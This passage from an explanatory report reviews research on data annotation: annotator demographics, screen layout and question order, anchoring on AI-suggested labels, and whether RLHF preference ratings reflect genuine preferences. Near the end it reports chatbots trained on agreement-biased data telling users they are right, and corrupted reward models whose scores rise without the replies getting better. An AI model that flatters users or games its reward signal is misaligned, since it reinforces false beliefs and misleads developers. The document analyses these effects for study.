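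Apparent differences between groups of annotators can also arise by chance from which items each group received. Hindu annotators in Measuring Hate Speech seemed to respond differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. But many of these comments had happened to go to Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

### Does the group matter once the individual is known?

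Many studies report group differences, but attempts to use them for prediction have often failed. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 US annotators, with a separate component for each annotator. They then added components shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled the annotators between groups so that the added components no longer corresponded to real groups.

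On women's labels, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without the group components, 62.3 with them and 62.4 with shuffled groups. On men's labels, it scored 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. No difference was statistically significant for any group. The fallacy in the paper's title is assuming that individuals behave like their group's average.

This experiment tested whether information about an annotator's group helps a model that has already learned that individual's habits. A developer recruiting new annotators doesn't know their habits yet. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) also tested that situation, with 2,614 annotators and five tasks: intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. They trained a language model to predict each annotator's answer from the text alone, from the text plus the annotator's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus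 an identification number for the annotator.

Demographic profiles improved the model's predictions for annotators in the training data, but identification numbers improved them much more, and adding profiles to the numbers did not help further. For annotators who were not in the training data, profiles barely improved on predictions from the text alone. The gains from profiles had come mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, whose profiles therefore identified them individually.

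*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. In its three offensiveness datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation among labels on the same item. In POPQUORN the maximum was 2.6%. Overall agreement was 63–71%, and two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

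Such small effects are nearly invisible in predictions about one person but can show up in averages. When a model predicts the average answer of n annotators, its expected squared error is

model's error + σ² / n

where σ² is the individual variation that demographics cannot explain. Suppose σ² is 0.20 and a demographic profile reduces the model's own error from 0.05 to 0.04. For one annotator, the total falls from 0.25 to 0.24, an improvement of 4%. For the average of 40 annotators, it falls from 0.055 to 0.045, an improvement of 18%. The profile is equally informative in both cases, but there is less noise to hide its contribution.

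The experiments followed this pattern. Giving language models a profile and having them reason about it barely changed their balanced accuracy on individual answers (0.588, compared with 0.587 without profiles). But their squared error in estimating the share of all annotators who would call an item offensive fell from 0.191 to 0.128. Part of that improvement may have come from reminding the models that annotators differ, making them less sure that everyone would agree, rather than from knowledge of groups. Without profiles, the models predicted for 37.1% of items that fewer than 10% of people would be offended, though this was true of only 16.8% of items. With profiles, they predicted it for about 26%. Shuffled profiles, like the shuffled groups of 2023, would help to separate the two explanations.

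A trait that barely predicts individual answers can still decide a label. Suppose 55% of group A and 45% of group B would call a post offensive. Group membership explains only 1% of the variation in individual answers, and guessing from it is right only 55% of the time. But a large pool from A would almost certainly label the post offensive by majority vote, and a large pool from B almost certainly would not. Most posts aren't so evenly balanced, so the composition of the pool matters mainly for borderline cases.

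The dispute therefore arises partly because the studies addressed different questions. There is strong evidence that demographic traits are poor predictors of how an individual will label. How far groups differ on average is still uncertain, because POPQUORN's estimates come from too few people. Better studies would have many annotators per group, give all groups the same items and include an annotator term in the statistical model. They would also analyse posts about the annotators' own groups separately. Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that LGBTQ annotators tend to find homophobic posts more toxic, and they expect group information to be more useful for such posts than for toxicity in general.

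### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly have language models assign labels. This may not remove human skew, because the models learned from human text and may side with some groups more than others. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash with those of human annotators in four datasets on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. All three models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's best.

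The estimated chance that a model agreed with an annotator ranged only from 46% to 55% across groups. The models agreed more with White annotators on POPQUORN's comments and emails, but more with non-White annotators on a separate set of toxicity labels. Disagreement among the human annotators about an item predicted the models' agreement far better than the annotators' demographics did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern, but their categories may hide some of the problem. They combined all non-White annotators into one group, although in POPQUORN the estimate for Asian annotators fell between those for Black and Hispanic annotators. If those differences are real, a model could be far from both Black and Hispanic annotators and still look close to their average.

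The three models also generally leaned towards the same groups within each dataset, so labels from several models may look like independent opinions when they are not. If a developer replaces 100 annotators with one model, that model labels every item, and any lean it has becomes a systematic error.

### The "Ghost Annotator"

Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, make a stronger claim about whom models resemble. They asked four small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to rate harmful posts, and selected the cases where a model chose a label that no human had chosen. They used the mismatch scores on those cases to build a profile of each model, the "ghost annotator". They then built similar profiles of human annotators from D3CODE's data, ranked the humans by similarity to the ghost, and calculated the share of each group that was in the closest quarter. If group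 made no difference, that share would be about 25%.

When the ghost came from any of three other datasets, young men from Sub-Saharan Africa had the lowest figure, about 21–22%, and women aged 30–50 from Oceania had the highest, about 28–29%. The young African men were also the largest group in the annotator pool, with 169 people. The paper concludes that a group's size in the pool does not explain how well models match it, and that recruiting more annotators from under-represented groups is not enough.

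That conclusion doesn't follow, because the researchers only prompted the models and never trained them on this pool's labels. The number of African men among the annotators therefore could not have affected the models' behaviour. To find out whether recruitment helps, researchers would have to train models on labels from pools with different shares of African men and compare the results.

The disparity is also less certain than it appears. With 169 people, chance would typically move the figure by about 3 percentage points either way, so 21–22% is close to the figure expected if group made no difference. Twelve combinations of model and dataset gave nearly the same result, but these results are not independent because all twelve ranked the same human annotators. When the ghost came from D3CODE's own posts, African men had the lowest figure for only two of the four models, and for one model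 their figure was above 25%. Closeness to the ghost is also hard to interpret, because the ghost represents a model's behaviour when the model disagrees with everyone. An annotator who resembles the ghost therefore does not necessarily agree with the model.

Lai and colleagues suggest that the models absorbed a shared bias from the web text their developers first trained them on. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training text, so it cannot test this explanation.

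### Annotators who submit a chatbot's answers

A developer who pays for human judgement may unknowingly receive a chatbot's instead, if crowd workers or survey respondents paste questions into one and submit its answers. Suppose each of five annotators has an independent 30% chance of doing this on any given item, and all use the same chatbot, which gives each of them the same answer. On about 16% of items, at least three of them will submit the chatbot's answer, which will then win a majority vote regardless of how the others label the item.

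Annotators who copy answers from a chatbot could raise agreement statistics, as shared mistakes do. A dataset could also list a demographically balanced pool of annotators even though one model produced many of the labels, and an analyst would then find smaller differences between groups than really exist. Requiring written justifications, as HelpSteer3-Preference did for every choice, offers limited protection because a chatbot can write those too. Asking the same questions again weeks later is also a weak test, since honest annotators change many of their answers and a chatbot may change fewer.

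## How much do question wording, screen layout and order change the labels?

The same annotators can give different labels if a developer changes the annotation instrument. To measure this, researchers randomly divide annotators into groups, give every group the same items, and vary only the instrument. Most of these experiments have varied the screen layout or the question order. The best-known evidence on wording comes from surveys. Kern and colleagues note that people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

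### One task, five sets of screens

In late 2022, Kern and colleagues hired 917 annotators in the US to label 3,000 English tweets from the collection of Davidson and colleagues from scratch. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. A tweet could get both labels, one or neither. The researchers randomly assigned each annotator to one of five versions of the task, and three people labelled every tweet in each version.

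| Version | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

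The version with the most hate-speech labels had a quarter more than the version with the fewest, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Some of the variation is chance, because each version had only about 180 annotators and some people are stricter than others. But if annotators' individual rates of labelling hate speech have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, chance alone would typically make two versions differ by only about 1.6 points, much too little to explain the gap.

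The effect may be smaller on ordinary tweets, because Kern and colleagues deliberately chose many difficult ones. The earlier annotators had disagreed about 64% of the sample. A tweet that nearly everyone finds hateful will probably get the same label however the screen is laid out.

### What the models learned

Kern and colleagues then trained a separate set of models on the labels from each version, using BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards. They trained each model on 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750 against the labels from all five versions. They repeated the training ten times for every model and averaged the results.

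The models' balanced accuracy differed little between versions. This measure averages a model's success rate on tweets that have the label and its success rate on tweets that don't, so guessing scores 50%. Scores ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. These gaps may partly reflect which annotators happened to be in each group, since all ten training runs for a version used the same people's labels.

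Models did not score better on test labels from the version they were trained on than on labels from the other versions. The offensive-language models trained on labels from the single-screen version scored worst on every test set, including the one from that version.

Models with similar accuracy can still classify posts differently. Kern and colleagues compared the models' predictions using Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On offensive language, models from the four multi-screen versions agreed closely with one another (0.86 to 0.90) but less with the single-screen model (0.68 to 0.75). A platform that switched between the single-screen model and one of the others would see little change in accuracy but would flag a noticeably different set of posts.

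### Which question comes first

An earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022), found a larger effect of question order. Annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, a difference of 7.3 points. Order hardly changed the share labelled offensive, which was 33.8% when that question came first and 35.4% when it came second, so annotators were not generally more likely to say yes to the first question.

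The 2023 experiment included the same reversal, with two screens per tweet, and the hate-speech share changed by only 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but chance differences between annotators could produce a gap that large. Using a single screen also had inconsistent effects. In 2022, the single screen produced more offensive-language labels than either two-screen version (40.0%), while in 2023 it produced fewer. The instrument clearly matters, but a developer would struggle to predict from these results which way a particular change will move the labels.

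### Why layout and order matter

Several mechanisms could be at work, and most of the experiments can't separate them.

Survey researchers call it "satisficing" when people settle for a good enough answer instead of looking for the best one. On the single screen, an annotator could tick one label for a tweet that deserved two and move on, which would explain why both labels were rarest there. The offensive-language share was about 7 points lower than on two screens, while the hate-speech share was only about 2 points lower. This fits annotators ticking the hate-speech button, which came first, and then stopping. But seeing the two categories side by side may instead have made annotators focus on how they differ and treat them as alternatives. Kern and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have included a version with the buttons reversed.

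The previous item can also change how an annotator labels the next one. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation that reviews this research, reports a **contrast effect** in the 2022 experiment, where annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. Suppose 60% of annotators would call a borderline tweet hateful after a mild tweet, but only 45% would after a vicious one. If a fixed order always puts it after a vicious tweet, a large group will almost certainly label it "not hateful" by majority vote. If the order is random and half of the preceding tweets are vicious, 52.5% will call it hateful, which is a majority.

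Random order is harder to arrange in active learning, where the model being trained selects the items that people label next. It may select a run of similar or difficult items, and Beck warns that the resulting order effects could offset some of the savings in labelling costs.

Fatigue changes the labels over the course of a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (2024), Beck and four colleagues found that annotators became less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as the task went on, although Beck describes the effect as small. The 2023 results show a similar pattern. When annotators went through all their tweets once for each label, they marked 59.0% as offensive if they judged offensiveness in the first pass and 54.4% if they judged it in the second. For hate speech, the figures were 33.5% and 31.8%.

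Tiredness is a plausible explanation, but people may also find a tweet less shocking the second time they read it. Neither explains why even the second pass produced more hate-speech labels than any version in which annotators decided on both labels for one tweet before moving to the next. Shuffling the tweets would keep later tweets from getting systematically milder labels than earlier ones, but it would not restore the labels that tired annotators failed to assign.

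Annotators may also avoid answers that create extra work. Survey respondents sometimes learn that a "yes" leads to follow-up questions and start saying "no". The same could happen if annotators have to explain why a post is hateful but can mark one harmless with a click. HelpSteer3-Preference reduced this incentive by requiring a justification for every choice.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of extra work. They asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed each figure to an AI on screen, but had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type the right ones.

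Participants who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. They also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference in accuracy was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work therefore shifted errors towards accepting wrong figures without lowering overall accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss the shift.

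### Examples in the instructions

Every annotator on a project usually reads the same instructions, so a misleading example can produce a systematic error. In the tutorial for the 2023 experiment, the example of offensive language was a cheerful tweet that used a vulgar word to celebrate getting a new apartment. An annotator could reasonably conclude that any tweet with that word is offensive, whatever its tone. If many annotators followed that rule, a model trained on their labels would learn to look for the word. All five versions used the same tutorial, so the experiment can't show whether the example affected the labels in this way.

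There is less direct evidence on copied examples than on screen layout. Beck cites research showing that how instructions are written affects the labels and the annotators' bias, and an earlier study in which guidelines improved label quality. Beck also describes a 2019 experiment by Sap and colleagues, who had found that models rated African American English as more toxic than other English. Annotators labelled fewer statements as toxic when the instructions told them to consider the writer's dialect and likely racial background.

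### Suggestions from an AI

Many projects now have an AI propose labels and ask people to check them. This can save money, but people may anchor on the AI's suggestions, meaning they stay close to the first answer they see. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides strong evidence of anchoring because it included a control group that saw no suggestions.

In one study, annotators read 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccines and community support in New York during the pandemic. Five people labelled each excerpt, choosing from 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus", and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, the annotators' majority choices matched 40% of the labels proposed by GPT-4. When other annotators saw GPT-4's proposals first, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the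 proposals. Annotators still adopted most of the suggestions when the screen said an AI had made them.

GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data appeared to show about the community. Unassisted annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, which made it the rarest personal motive for vaccination, while annotators who saw the suggestions found it in 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right labels while avoiding wrong ones, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues judged it against labels from people who had seen its own suggestions. Some suggestions may have helped annotators notice themes they would otherwise have missed, and the experiment had no independent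 answer key to check this. But labels that a model has influenced this strongly can't fairly test that model.

The annotators took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them. An extra question about the quality of the suggestions may account for the increase.

The emissions experiment is weaker evidence of anchoring because it had no group that worked without AI suggestions. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. The low rate may not reflect deference to the AI, because many participants apparently trusted their own misreading of the tables more than its suggestions. On one table, 79% rejected a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who did not know the rules.

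Beck and colleagues also varied the first three suggestions, making them all correct for some people and all wrong for others. This had no clear effect on how people judged the remaining seven. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey about AI a week or more earlier, sceptics accepted fewer wrong suggestions but also rejected more correct ones, and were more accurate overall.

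Anchoring can also introduce a bias that reviewers would not otherwise have shown. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a simulated hiring task in which participants' choices showed little bias without recommendations, but participants followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time.

### Tests on newer models

Apart from some work on rating-scale formats, researchers have published little on whether the effects of question wording, layout and order carry over to newer models trained on the labels. A more capable model might fit its training labels more closely, including any consistent bias in them. But it might also depend less on those labels for what it knows about offensive language, and only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

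*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models as annotators. Seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, labeled the same 3,000 tweets in 12 versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the models judged the two labels together, with either one first, or in separate requests, whether they received tweets one at a time or in batches of six, and whether they also had to state their confidence.

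The models' labels were less consistent when the version of the task changed. Median agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same version and 0.76 between different versions. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all combinations of model and version. Much of that range came from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and GPT-4o mini 39.8%.

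Reiter and colleagues compared this variation with the human labels from 2023, leaving out the versions that asked for confidence because the human annotators were not asked for theirs. Across versions, the share of tweets labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points for the models and 3.3 for people. For hate speech, the figures were 5.1 and 2.7. The comparison is rough because the models and people were given different sets of versions, and no human version presented tweets in batches of six. But it does not support the idea that replacing people with language models removes the problem.

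Tests on people also don't predict how a language model's labels will change. Asking for both labels together reduced the share that people labelled offensive by about 6 points, but raised the models' average share by 1 to 3 points. Batching raised the hate-speech share for three of the models and lowered it for the other four.

These effects can be far larger than the margin of error researchers normally report. With 3,000 tweets, random sampling alone gives a margin of about 1.5 points either way for the share labelled offensive. When Reiter and colleagues also included variation between versions and models, the margin rose to 12.8 points. Labelling more tweets with one model and one version would shrink only the 1.5-point margin.

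### Tested changes and untested advice

Researchers have tested several changes to the instrument or the conditions of the work, with mixed results:

| Change | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Several screens instead of one | Both labels more common; offensive-language models 2–3 points more accurate, no consistent gain for hate speech | Kern and colleagues |
| Requiring a typed correction | Fewer corrections, little change in accuracy | Beck and colleagues |
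| Bonus for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful change | Beck and colleagues |
| Stating that suggestions come from an AI | Annotators still adopted most of them | Schroeder and colleagues |
| Asking annotators to consider dialect and race | Fewer statements labelled toxic | Beck |
| Saying that the labels will help medical research | More people took part, and they produced more and better labels | Beck |

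On matters of opinion, a change in the labels is not necessarily an improvement. Kern and colleagues concluded that none of their five versions was clearly the best. The case for mentioning dialect is stronger because the instruction addresses a specific mistake, reading ordinary African American English as hostile. Evidence on bonuses from other experiments is also mixed. Beck cites one study in which performance pay improved the labels and several in which it did not, and reports that higher pay generally increases the quantity of work but not its quality. Asking annotators to explain their answers can improve quality, but experienced workers were less likely to give an explanation when it was optional.

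Other common advice comes mostly from survey research. In their 2026 course, Eckman and colleagues recommend piloting the task with a few annotators, using plain language, and keeping definitions on the screen instead of behind a link. They call these tested principles, but the tests they refer to were done on surveys. Their advice to shuffle the items separately for each annotator has more direct support, because labelling experiments have found the order effects that shuffling is meant to spread out.

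Kern and colleagues suggest dividing annotators among several screen layouts. This would let a developer see how much the layout matters, though the average of several layouts is not necessarily closer to what people really think. Beck and colleagues propose that one group flag wrong suggestions and another correct them, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by reporting an error. Schroeder and colleagues suggest reducing anchoring by showing the model's confidence or some alternative labels, but their experiment gave annotators only one set of suggestions for each excerpt.

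## Do the ratings used to train chatbots record what people prefer?

A developer who trains a chatbot on preference data assumes that annotators have preferences about its replies and that their answers reveal those preferences. But an annotator with no preference still has to answer, and the reward model is trained on that answer like any other.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) illustrate it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* with an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years earlier. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred its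 reply.

As explained earlier, the reward model fits a score, r, to each reply using the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. If 60 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting model predicts 60%, and the gap between the scores is

r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

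If the developer then trained the chatbot only to earn high scores, it would always give A, because A scores higher every time. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, which softens the result. In the ideal case, the chatbot's odds of giving A instead of B become

new odds = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. With even odds at the start and λ = 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A about 98% of the time. Only with λ = 1 would it reproduce the annotators' 60–40 split. Even a chatbot that began by giving B nine times out of ten would end up, with λ = 0.1, giving A about six times as often as B.

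The 60–40 split could have arisen in several ways. Perhaps 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. Or perhaps 20% prefer A and the other 80% have no preference and pick at random, so that half of them choose A. The reward model learns a gap of 0.41 in both cases, although in the second nobody prefers B.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether raters' answers are preferences before deciding how to combine them. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later researchers found that people also form preferences while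 answering. For example, people's choices about a treatment depend on whether it is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four kinds. The examples and counts below come from 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave very different ratings to the same reply.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Example, with ratings out of 100 | Cases | Proposed treatment |
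|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the instrument or screen annotators |
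| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Some researchers propose testing whether people answer consistently when they see the same item again later, when its wording changes, when the order of two replies is reversed, and when several items concern the same value. These tests can't detect annotators who consistently interpret the question differently from the developer. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" could still pass every test, even if the developer meant "informative".

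### Repeated ratings in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking participants, including samples matched to the UK and US censuses, who rated chatbots without any guidelines on what makes a good reply. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in this dataset where the same person gave ratings at least 15 points apart to the same model's identical reply to an identical prompt. They classed 57% of these cases as non-attitudes. That percentage doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole, because they selected the cases for their inconsistency.

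The classification also depends on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and they classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes. But the matching did not require the earlier conversation to be the same, and "You're welcome" may deserve a lower rating after bad advice. PRISM participants also rated several models' replies to the same message, so their rating of a plain greeting could depend on how good the other replies were.

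It is unclear how often people in PRISM contradict themselves. In the main analysis, ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 similar pairs (19.9%). In a robustness check in the same paper, with the same similarity threshold, they differed by that much in 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (54.9%). Both counts matched prompts without requiring the replies to match, but rating different replies differently is not inconsistent. Of the 136 pairs, 70 had different replies to an identical prompt. The larger count probably has the same flaw, because its rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical.

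### Rewording and filtering in PluriHarms

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They judged requests to a chatbot and did not compare its replies, so their ratings are only indirect evidence about preference data.

Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. The figure was 5% for harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator rated the reactor request 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some decisions are debatable. For example, one question about finding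 flaws in software specified "without exploiting them", while its pair asked for detailed steps.

The paper's best-known result, as stated in its abstract, is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. The detailed results support smaller effects. In simulations with five annotators per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. Verdicts also change more easily in PluriHarms than on ordinary prompts, because Li and colleagues aimed to draw 64% of the prompts from the middle of the harm scale.

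The filter can also misclassify careful ratings as inconsistent. It divides the variance of a person's ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 is supposed to indicate weak or absent preferences, but the prompts within a theme differ in severity. An annotator who rates five self-harm prompts 95 each has a ratio of 0. Another who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, in order of severity, could easily have a ratio near 1, despite judging more carefully.

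This may explain why the annotators classified as inconsistent also gave lower harm ratings. The correlation between the ratio and a person's average rating was −0.65, so filtering on this ratio would mainly remove lenient people. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the pattern as inconsistency biasing the ratings, but their measure can't rule out that strict annotators rated everything in a theme near the top of the scale.

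### Who would the filter remove?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether the traits of 97 PluriHarms annotators predicted their inconsistency ratios, and concluded that traits explained almost none of the variation. This is reassuring about individual annotators, but small average differences between groups can still matter when a developer discards half the pool.

Women's ratios were 0.044 higher than other annotators', with a standard error of 0.024. This difference is about half the standard deviation between annotators, which was only about 0.09. If the difference is real and the pool has equal numbers of women and men, removing the less consistent half of annotators would remove about 60% of the women and 40% of the men. The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to one twice as large. The estimates for Black and LGBTQ annotators are smaller and less certain.

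The filter tends to remove lenient annotators, which could affect groups differently. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, though the effects were small, and all the traits they kept explained only 2.3% of the variation. The filter would therefore tend to remove more men, which is the opposite of what the estimate for women suggests. So there is fairly good evidence that the filter would remove a viewpoint, but not that it would remove any particular demographic group. A developer could check for both by comparing the pool before and after filtering.

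Nobody has shown that this filter makes a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call that an open question.

### The information in unstable answers

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that an unstable preference can be informative. If someone chooses A 75% of the time, they have a weak preference for A, and a developer can reasonably train on it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some evidence of how stable people's choices are. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot replies after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. Ignoring ties, 68% is what we would expect if everyone chose their favoured reply 80% of the time, because

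0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

We would also expect 68% of the answers to match if 36% of the choices were completely stable and the other 64% were coin flips, since half of the coin flips would match. The test therefore can't distinguish weak preferences from a mixture of firm preferences and non-attitudes. Asking a third time would not help, because both explanations predict three matching answers in 52% of cases.

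For training, the distinction matters less than whether the unstable answers lean in one direction. Random answers shrink the gap between scores but don't reverse it. Suppose 80% of people prefer A, and a fault swaps a random 30% of the recorded choices. The recorded share for A falls to 62% and the gap between scores falls from 1.39 to 0.49, but A still scores higher.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped labels in a public preference dataset before training reward models. Randomly swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average score gap took random swaps of 16% for one model and 33% for a larger one. But swapping the 30% of pairs with the narrowest gaps almost eliminated the signal. Mistakes concentrated on close calls did much more harm than the same number spread at random.

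Wu also tested whether people know what they chose. Fifty annotators picked the better of two replies and then explained their choice on a new page. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed the reply they had rejected, and they didn't object in 91% of them. This is a reason to distrust written justifications, but it doesn't show that the original choices were meaningless. The page had no A or B label, so to notice the swap, people had to remember unfamiliar text that they had little reason to memorise.

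Average preferences can be stable even if individuals are inconsistent. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot replies, preferences estimated from random halves of the data agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability of about 0.97. But this doesn't rule out a shared bias, and neither does high agreement between annotators.

A developer could collect better evidence cheaply by repeating some items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of them and estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend 15 to 20 repeated items per annotator, which is enough to estimate how stable a whole pool's ratings are. It is not enough to rank individual annotators, because even with 20 repeats, the estimate of one person's consistency has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

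Hesitation may be another useful sign. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read pairs of replies and found more disagreement among those who went back and forth between the two at least twice. A developer could give these comparisons less weight instead of discarding a person's work.

### Length, agreement and confidence

The 60–40 calculation also applies to length. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a chatbot trained with λ = 0.1 would give the longer reply about 98% of the time.

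Wu's reward models show that a model can learn to score replies partly by length when its training labels contain no information about quality. The correlation between a reply's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of the labels had been swapped, which removed that information. These figures describe the models' scores, not people's preferences. Part of the 0.16 correlation may reflect quality, because longer replies can contain more useful information. Measuring a bias towards length would require pairs of replies that differ in length but not in content.

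The corrupted models could also mislead a developer who watched only their scores. Wu used each one to pick the highest-scoring reply from a set of up to 64. The winning score rose with the number of replies, even for the model trained with half the labels swapped. But a reward model trained on the original labels scored the replies picked by that model no higher than randomly chosen ones.

A bias toward agreement is more troubling, because a chatbot that tells users they are right can reinforce false beliefs. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed human preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. It also cites work by Shapira and colleagues on how training can then amplify this tendency. The mechanism is the same one that turns a 60–40 split into near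 certainty.

But people don't reward every attempt to please them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 87 participants compare replies to their own questions, written with and without access to personal information about them. When researchers told the models to use that information wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised reply 34.6% of the time and the ordinary one 49.3%. When researchers told the models to use it only when it would clearly help, the figures were 43.3% and 40.6%. The researchers chose questions for which the information made a large difference, so the results may not apply to routine ones.

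Existing reward models predicted these participants' clear preferences only 58.8% of the time on average, and the models chose personalised replies much more often than the participants did. A model fitted to the participants' own judgements predicted their preferences 72.8% of the time. Data from one setting can therefore be a poor guide to preferences in another, even if the original annotators answered sincerely.

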